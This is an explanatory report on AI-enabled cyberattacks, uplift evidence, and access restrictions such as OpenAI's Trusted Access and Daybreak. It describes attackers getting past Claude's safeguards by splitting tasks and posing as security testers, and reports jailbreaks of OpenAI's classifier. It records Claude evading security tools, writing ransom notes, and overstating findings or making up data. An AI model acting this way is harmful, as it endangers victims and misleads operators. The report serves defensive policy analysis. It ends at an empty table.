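# AI-enabled cyberattacks and the decision to restrict frontier AI models

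## How AI models can help attackers, and how developers can limit access

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which the attacker uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model for some or all of the work. These are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to instructions. Engineers call a model an agent when it has tools that run commands and return the results, so that it can work through a long task in many steps. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A handful of companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

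Since late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have warned that their newest models can find and exploit software flaws well enough to endanger the public. For that reason, they have withheld some models, delayed others, and offered some only to vetted customers. Whether restricting a model makes sense depends largely on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, and on how long the restriction keeps them from gaining that added ability.

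### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) built Google DeepMind's tests of AI models around that version in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Four broader stages are enough to follow most real cases.

An attacker first needs a way in, such as a vulnerability (a software flaw that could let someone make the program do what its owner does not allow) or an employee who gives away a password. A model can gather information about the target, search code for flaws and write persuasive messages to staff. Software flaws are the most common route. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that they accounted for 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. Phone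 calls that trick staff came second at 11%. In a broader yearly survey by the telecoms company Verizon, flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

The next step is exploitation. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to let an attacker do something, such as run commands on the machine. A model can draft an exploit, test it and correct it.

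The attacker now controls one machine, often an unimportant one, and has to spread to the machines that matter, a process called lateral movement. This usually involves searching an unfamiliar network for passwords and further weaknesses, so a model has to interpret what it finds as it goes. In the last stage, the attacker steals data, destroys it, or locks it for ransom. A model can help with theft by finding the sensitive documents in a large store of files and automating the copying.

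Attackers have so far used models more for some of these stages than for others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Anthropic's model Claude to write malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. Those accounts had the highest average risk scores in the sample. The figures cover only Anthropic customers whose activity left enough detail to classify.

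AI adds most to the total danger when it helps with the stage that was holding attackers back. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk comes from AI making a laborious stage easy, such as finding an unknown flaw, which can take an expert months. Help with a stage that was already easy changes much less. Many intrusions also need no advanced skill. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not regard that year's breaches as the direct result of AI.

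### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Suppose a photo-album program reserves memory for a 200-character caption but never checks the caption's length. Someone who reads the code and notices the missing check has discovered a vulnerability. A picture with a longer caption will probably crash the program, which is little more than a nuisance. To build an exploit, the attacker must create a picture whose extra characters land in memory in a way that makes the program run the attacker's commands, and must also get past the protections that modern systems have against this.

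Tests show that AI models can often trigger a security flaw without being able to build a working exploit for it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser and had them attack the unfixed code, with safeguards switched off. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, triggered the right flaw in 11 cases but produced only 2 working exploits. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public, triggered the right flaw in 14 cases and produced 8 working exploits. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI also found a clear jump in exploit-building with Mythos Preview. It found much weaker evidence of a jump in discovering flaws, partly because earlier models were already good at that.

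Defenders also need to find flaws and write exploits. A software company has to find the flaws in its products before it can fix them, and a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Many organisations also pay penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission and report what they find. A developer that trained a model to be useless for attacks would therefore make it much less useful to defenders too.

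An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Rushing that process is risky, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than making fixes.

Attackers can exploit a vulnerability until defenders install a fix. The worst case for defenders is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. But publishing a fix also creates a risk, because it helps attackers find the flaw while many machines are still running the old version. Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a flaw this way. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix. In a second test, on 21 Windows fixes,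 Xiao and colleagues used Mythos Preview to produce eight complete exploits at about $2,000 each, sooner than Microsoft's usual automatic schedule would have delivered the fixes to any machine. To turn an exploit into a campaign, an attacker still has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

This interval was shrinking before the strongest models arrived. The average time from a fix to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2025, then, attackers struck an average of seven days before a fix was available. AI that builds exploits faster makes this existing problem worse, and faster patching helps only against flaws that someone has already reported.

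### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with the other tools available. A model that explains a common hacking program gives little uplift to someone who could have looked up the manual. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, accordingly compare people who have the model with people who have search engines, public documents and ordinary software. They express the result as a ratio:

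U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning that needs the closest scrutiny, because the model has turned someone harmless into a threat. They also want every study to test the AI alone, to show whether the person contributed anything.

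As other models are released, attackers can do more without the newest one. Once they can freely download a model almost as good, restricting the newest one denies them only the difference in capability.

A model can help a novice do something they couldn't do before, which increases the number of capable attackers. It can speed up an expert, who then attacks more targets in the same time. Or it can carry out an attack alone, so that the supply of skilled people no longer limits the number of attacks. Evidence for one of these effects is poor evidence for the others, as two trials illustrate.

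The first study tested people of modest skill. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, commissioned it from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants hacking tasks and gave half of them access to AI. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The models dated from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

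The second study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience, and gave each person eight hours to probe a practice network. One member of each pair could use an AI agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Participants with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, against 5.6 without, which gives a U of about 2.7. More of them also got past the outer machines into the internal network, 65% against 15%. The agent working alone made 22 findings, more than the average in either group, but never reached the internal network. It ran alone only once, so this is weak evidence that it could not have done so. A researcher who counted only findings would still have ranked the agent alone first, and would have missed that people with AI reached the internal network most often.

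### Kinds of evidence

Most published results come from tests on models alone, which are quick and cheap to repeat. The simplest is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. A CTF can show that a model has a particular skill, but it has a stated goal and a definite solution, while an intruder in a real network has to decide which openings are worth pursuing. The strongest models also solve nearly all the tasks in some older collections, so those collections can no longer show which of these models is better.

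Exploit benchmarks are standard sets of tasks built on vulnerabilities from real software. One of them, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of each flaw and has to build an exploit with the usual protections turned off. A high score is therefore evidence of skill at exploitation, but it does not show whether the model could have found the flaw or bypassed the protections.

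A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attack can run from start to finish. Unlike the other two tests, it tests whether a model can link the stages of an attack. However, the designers have usually arranged the weaknesses into a path that leads to the goal, and a real network may not have one.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that success on such tasks gives only limited insight into the actual risk, and objects that many researchers present it as direct evidence of danger. Trials with people come closer to measuring the risk because they include a comparison with what people can do unaided. But they are slow. RAND's participants finished in January 2026, and the results came out in late May, when newer models were already in use.

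Reports of real attacks are the only direct evidence of what attackers do. Security teams at AI companies publish them regularly. For instance, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such reports leave out attackers the company didn't notice and those who used another company's model. Trends in them are also hard to interpret. The share of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within a year, but they say better detection may explain part of the rise. The reports also can't show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

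### Ways of limiting access

A developer that considers a model dangerous has several options. The table sets them out from the loosest to the strictest.

| Option | Who can use the model | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads its files | None after release |
| General release with safeguards | Any customer | Can block requests and close accounts |
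| Tiered access | Any customer, with stronger or less restricted versions for vetted users | The same, and knows who the vetted users are |
| A few named partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Chooses each user, and can limit the purpose |
| No release | The developer's own staff | Full control, unless the files leak |
| Delayed training | Nobody, since the model does not yet exist | Can decide later whether to build it |

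*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a similar scale, on which greater openness lets outsiders examine a system and spreads power more widely but makes misuse harder to control. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, publishing four sizes over nine months while it studied the possible harms. When it published the largest version that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

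Releasing a model's weights is the only access decision that a developer cannot reverse. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model privately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) states that users can easily remove the safety measures from open-weight models and that misuse is hard to monitor.

When a model is on general release, the developer runs it on its own computers and relies on safeguards. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, and running classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get help that the safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards also hinder honest users, because a defender's question about a flaw can look just like an attacker's. Refusals may slow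 people down without stopping them. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

Developers use tiered access to try to separate attackers from defenders by checking who users are. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) page has listed three tiers for security professionals, with less blocking for those who qualify. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In *Asymmetry by Design*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that access should narrow as a model's abilities grow, but that some defenders should have it even at the strictest setting.

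When a developer gives a model to fewer organisations, it matters more which ones it chooses. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a set of large companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their products are used almost everywhere, so their fixes protect many people. Hospitals and water utilities were harder to reach this way, and Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that many of them could use such a model without extra staff and money. Keeping a model from all outsiders avoids having to choose who gets it, but then no defender benefits and nobody can check the developer's claims. It also works only if the model's weights don't leak. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered access through its own servers.

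All these restrictions only give defenders more time. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and a rival state might catch up sooner by building or stealing a comparable model. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how many flaws defenders can fix before others catch up, and on how much everyone else loses by going without a useful model in the meantime.

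## Attackers caught using commercial AI models

Much of the public evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies that run the models. When a company catches an attacker using its model, it can read what the attacker asked for and what the model did in response, but it usually sees less of what happened on the victims' machines. Anthropic published two detailed cases in 2025, both involving attackers who used Claude Code, its programming agent.

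### A one-person extortion operation

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The criminal did not lock the victims' files, as ransomware gangs usually do. The operation, which Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher.

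The criminal used Claude at every stage of the attacks. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and copied data. When its first attempts to hide the criminal's tools from security software failed, it tried other methods. It analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal gave it a file of standing instructions, which included preferred methods and a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Claude decided how to get into a network and which data to take within those instructions.

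Anthropic gave no figure for Claude's share of the work and did not say whether any victim paid. Its statements about the human role differ. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans remained "very much in the loop" in the same operation.

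Criminals were stealing data and extorting its owners long before AI agents existed. If Anthropic's account is right, AI mainly increased the number of victims one person could handle in a month. Anthropic also describes a different effect in the August report, in which people with few technical skills used Claude to develop ransomware. Anthropic says this would once have taken years of training.

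### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 entities in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

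The group built a program around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Most of the hacking tools were open-source programs that penetration testers also use.

Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, requests came several times a second, far too fast for a person. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and get inside, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the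 attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the human review took 5 to 20 minutes.

These figures measure how much of the work the human operators and Claude each did. They don't measure how much the attack depended on each, because ten minutes of good judgement about a target can decide whether hours of automated work succeed. Anthropic also did not say how much skilled labour went into building the program that directed Claude.

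Claude made errors that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of the discoveries it presented as important were public information. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic described as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some researchers urged caution about the case because it had little independent validation, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. In its published account, Anthropic included no technical indicators, such as network addresses or traces of malicious files, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. It also named no victims and did not explain why it held a Chinese state-sponsored group responsible.

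Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, and a dramatic account of Claude's abilities may help to sell it. In the same document, the company called those abilities "crucial for cyber defense" and urged security teams to try AI. But it also disclosed unflattering facts, including that the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign. The missing indicators are a reason to treat the 80 to 90% figure as one company's estimate, but they are not evidence that the campaign didn't happen.

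### Cases from 2026

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the method it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The National (2026) reported that one X user responded that the company was again making claims nobody could verify. But the hacking cases in the new report are easier to check than GTG-1002 was, because Anthropic published network addresses, web domains or the names of malicious programs for several of them.

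One case also has partial support from another company. Anthropic described Russian-speaking spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. Its attribution agrees with public reporting that linked the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The spies broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used this access to direct guests to malicious software. Microsoft had reported this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but only Anthropic could see what the spies had asked Claude to do.

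These spies used AI agents to check whether security products recognised the group's malicious programs, and to rebuild the programs until the products no longer did. Once security companies learn to recognise a malicious program, they block it everywhere, which forces its makers to spend time on a new one. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

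Criminals have used AI to carry out attacks faster. Anthropic described several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That attacker also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. According to CyberInsider's account of Google's September 2026 threat report, a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

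In the clearest case of one person doing a team's work, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform, and built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

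For a month, the activist ran this campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to a model. The ShinyHunters affiliates also used stolen keys for some of their attacks. Requests made with stolen keys appear to the company running the model to come from the keys' rightful owners, so identity checks on customers give less protection against attackers who can steal keys.

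More automated attacks did not always do more damage. Anthropic noted that a person had directed every step in several of its most serious cases. Even in the more automated operations, people usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic concluded that the ability to coordinate AI agents, rather than technical skill, now distinguished high-risk attackers from the rest.

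OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a more modest effect in October 2025. It stated that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster, and that OpenAI did not see them gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. In one case, OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and scripts. Their activity matched the needs of Chinese intelligence, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Two months after the report, OpenAI warned about the hacking abilities of its own upcoming models.

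Anthropic's later cases are more serious, but they fit part of OpenAI's description. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. Anthropic wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI had reduced the labour each attack required. Attacks that take less labour can still do more harm in total, because criminals may find it worthwhile to attack organisations they would once have ignored.

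### Zero-days found or exploited with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the exploit as a script that could bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering systems. Several criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once, but they would still have needed a valid username and password for each system.

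Google's analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. They based this conclusion on the script, which had a tidy, textbook layout, long explanatory comments and a made-up severity score, all typical of AI-written code. They did not identify the model, but they did not think it was Google's Gemini.

Those traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The type of flaw is some further evidence that a model found it. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own security rule. Older automated tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss such mistakes, while language models are good at spotting them.

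Google warned the software's makers, who issued a fix, and believes its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the planned campaign. The criminals' errors probably also hindered it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

By contrast, the French-speaking activist used a new exploit on real victims. Anthropic reported that the exploit relied on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and gave the activist administrator rights on at least four sites. The activist developed and debugged the exploit with Claude. Anthropic did not say whether Claude or the activist first noticed the flaw, so Claude's role in discovering it is unclear.

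A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic labelled GTG-10007 ran the largest search for new flaws described in these reports. It set up Claude to examine the software inside security products and network devices around the clock. Claude identified possible flaws, wrote exploits for them and tested these on the group's own copies of the products, revising each exploit until it worked. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own lab, the group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

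The group tried to break into government organisations that used the same types of device, but Anthropic did not report that it got into any of them through the new flaws. Its members already had some training. Two were undergraduates at a school of computing, and one of them had worked as an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case is therefore better evidence that AI speeds up people with some training than that it turns novices into experts.

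Google observed APT45, a North Korean military group, sending AI models thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). Google's analysts thought that building such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI.

None of these cases clearly combines a flaw that AI found with a successful attack on a victim. In November 2026, Google reported that an AI framework had autonomously weaponised flaws in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). A system can do that with flaws that are already public, so such reports do not by themselves show that attackers are using AI to find zero-days.

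### Attack totals and the time to exploitation

If AI has a large effect on attacks, it should eventually show up in overall attack statistics. The most relevant measure is the time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw. In Mandiant's figures, this had fallen below zero by 2025, meaning that the attack came before the fix. AI is unlikely to explain most of that fall, because it began years before attackers had capable AI agents.

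Attackers can't produce a negative average just by studying published fixes faster. It means that zero-day attacks made up a large part of the sample or came very early. To attribute that to AI, investigators would have to show how the attackers found the zero-day flaws.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, later found that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The flaws AI discovers are also more likely to let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*. This is stronger evidence than a few individual cases, but it covers defenders as well as attackers. Software companies use AI to look for flaws in their own products, so a rise in discoveries can come before a fall in successful attacks. People may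 also choose to use AI on software where they expect the most dangerous flaws, which would affect the types it finds.

In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) argues that AI will eventually make software harder to exploit, but expects the danger to be greatest during a "critical window of risk" while developers strengthen existing code. DeSouza runs Google's security products business, which sells protection against this danger. The argument is a forecast, and attack figures from 2025 can't confirm it.

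Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its yearly counts of zero-day attacks may be incomplete. Researchers sometimes discover an attack long after it took place, so a year's total can rise later. The counts also don't record whether the attackers used AI. Google could tell that the criminals had used AI for their zero-day only because they left the model's comments and made-up score in the script, which a more careful attacker would have removed.

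Successful attacks and ransomware losses are even harder to link to AI. Losses depend on how many attacks take place, how many victims pay, and how well victims have backed up their data. Victims usually can't tell what an attacker asked a model to do, so they can't separate the losses that involved AI from those that didn't. Even if total losses stayed flat, AI might be helping both attackers and defenders.

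### Misuse that the reports miss

GTG-1002 operated for some time before its sustained activity exposed it, and attackers with stolen keys can mix their requests with those of real customers. The number of published cases is therefore a minimum. Anthropic also describes these cases as the most notable ones, so they are weak evidence of how a typical attacker uses AI.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observed that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each provider sees only some of the requests. If an attacker uses an open-weight model, there may be no provider to see the requests at all. Free programs such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the software that GTG-1002's operators had to build. An attacker who loses access to Claude can connect such a program to another model, and the ban would still look like a success in Anthropic's records.

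Anthropic has no comparison with the same attacker working without AI, so its investigators have to make an informed judgement about how much Claude added, rather than measuring it. They consider the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and often say that the work would once have needed a team.

The true effect probably varies a great deal from case to case, because the same amount of automated work could help an individual much more than a government. A state-sponsored group like GTG-1002 could have hired more hackers, so AI may mainly have saved it money and time. The activist had no team, and without AI would probably have reached far fewer than 14 organisations.

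These cases are also limited as evidence for decisions about restricting the strongest models. All the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Its safeguards and access limits may have kept attackers away from those stronger models, or some misuse may have escaped notice. Either way, attackers did serious damage with models that any customer could buy, and restricting only the strongest models would not have stopped them.

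At least one group has attacked AI companies with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group, Russian-speaking criminals whom Anthropic labelled GTG-50020, had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. They then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. They tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

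## OpenAI's first High-rated model and access for verified defenders

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its upcoming models might soon be capable of serious cyberattacks. The company said it was now planning "as though each new model could reach" High, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. Eight weeks later, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and released it to the public the same day.

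### The warning and the scores behind it

According to the December post, a model counts as High if it can either develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites.

OpenAI gave two scores on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are self-contained hacking exercises, as evidence that this level was near. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI's best model had become much better at these exercises in three months, but the scores don't show how much of the rise came from general progress, because GPT-5 was a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was built for programming.

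The newer model could also work for much longer on one task. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that this was the main reason for the warning (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). Matin added that attacks relying on long, repeated attempts "would be caught pretty easily" in a defended network. A CTF has no defenders watching, so a high score can't show whether a model would escape notice. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon.

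### Was GPT-5.3-Codex really High?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). But the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

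The system card also words the threshold differently from the December post. A High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The new wording omits meaningful help for a human attacker, which was enough to qualify under the December wording.

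OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill and set a minimum score for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three minimums. OpenAI considered reaching them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

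GPT-5.3-Codex improved most over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on OpenAI's cyber range, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. On CVE-Bench, a set of tasks built on real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models had the same CTF score, so that score doesn't explain the High rating.

Even the range result is limited evidence of real danger. A model passed a scenario if any of its 16 attempts succeeded, so the 80% pass rate does not mean 80% of its attacks would work. The simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack and less clutter than real networks. One of the three scenarios the model failed required it to avoid security software. It first got around the software through an oversight in the test, but failed once OpenAI fixed the oversight.

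In tests by the outside security lab Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general model that OpenAI had not treated as High, solved all of them. The older model also did better at finding and exploiting flaws, scoring 80% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 72%, although Irregular ran it with different agent software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a harder Irregular test that required planning an attack over many stages.

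The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in real software. The model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. These results are better evidence of useful skill than a CTF score, but to meet the threshold a model must also automate exploiting the bugs it finds.

### Safeguards at launch

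OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to the public. Any logged-in user of Codex, the company's programming agent, could use the model's advanced hacking skills by default unless OpenAI's monitoring intervened.

OpenAI divided cybersecurity requests by risk. The model would help fully with low-risk work, such as educational exercises. OpenAI classified complex exploitation and large-scale scanning as "high-risk dual use" because both defenders and attackers need them. It forbade harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or deploying malicious software.

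A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then judged how dangerous each request or answer was. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 89% of the dangerous answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepted many false alarms to miss fewer attacks. The false-alarm rate in everyday use would probably be lower, since most requests are easier to judge than those in the test.

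OpenAI's outside testers also spent 1,375 hours on this second model and found six universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on every dangerous request in a small test set. UK AISI developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of OpenAI's test requests when it had up to 200 tries at each.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that it could still detect and ban people who used them, and that it could fix any that became public. An attacker who needs 200 tries is also easier to notice than one who succeeds at once. But this defence depends on OpenAI catching the attacker before the attack does damage.

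### How Trusted Access for Cyber worked

Because the safeguards would also interrupt honest security work, OpenAI launched a programme for defenders on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot based on users' identity and how far OpenAI trusts them. The company also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

Most users did not have to apply, but those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep the advanced capabilities. Individuals did this through a page on ChatGPT, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only part of the programme.

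Verified users could do penetration testing, analyse malicious software and look for flaws with less interference. They still needed permission to test a system. OpenAI continued to forbid stealing data, making or deploying malicious software, and destructive testing.

When the monitoring flagged risky activity, OpenAI could send the user's requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. OpenAI warned on its *Cyber Safety* page that this could happen to legitimate users, who could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. At first OpenAI often applied such limits to whole accounts, but planned to judge most requests individually. In more serious cases, staff could review the activity, and OpenAI could warn the user, or restrict or ban the account. Verified users faced the same monitoring and could lose their access.

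### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to Daybreak

Over the following months, OpenAI began training separate models for verified defenders. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could look for flaws in compiled programs without their source code. At first, OpenAI offered it only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

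GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained this first version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In one of OpenAI's examples, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a test server, but refused to run the exploit against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber also complied with the request to run it against a live system.

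OpenAI then made trusted access part of Daybreak, a larger set of security products. When Daybreak launched in May, companies could also ask OpenAI to scan their software for flaws, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside an expansion of Daybreak on 22 June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) presented the expansion as a shift from finding flaws to fixing them.

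In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI recommended Blue for most defenders. Red gave access to specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be better at building exploits and to refuse less.

| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
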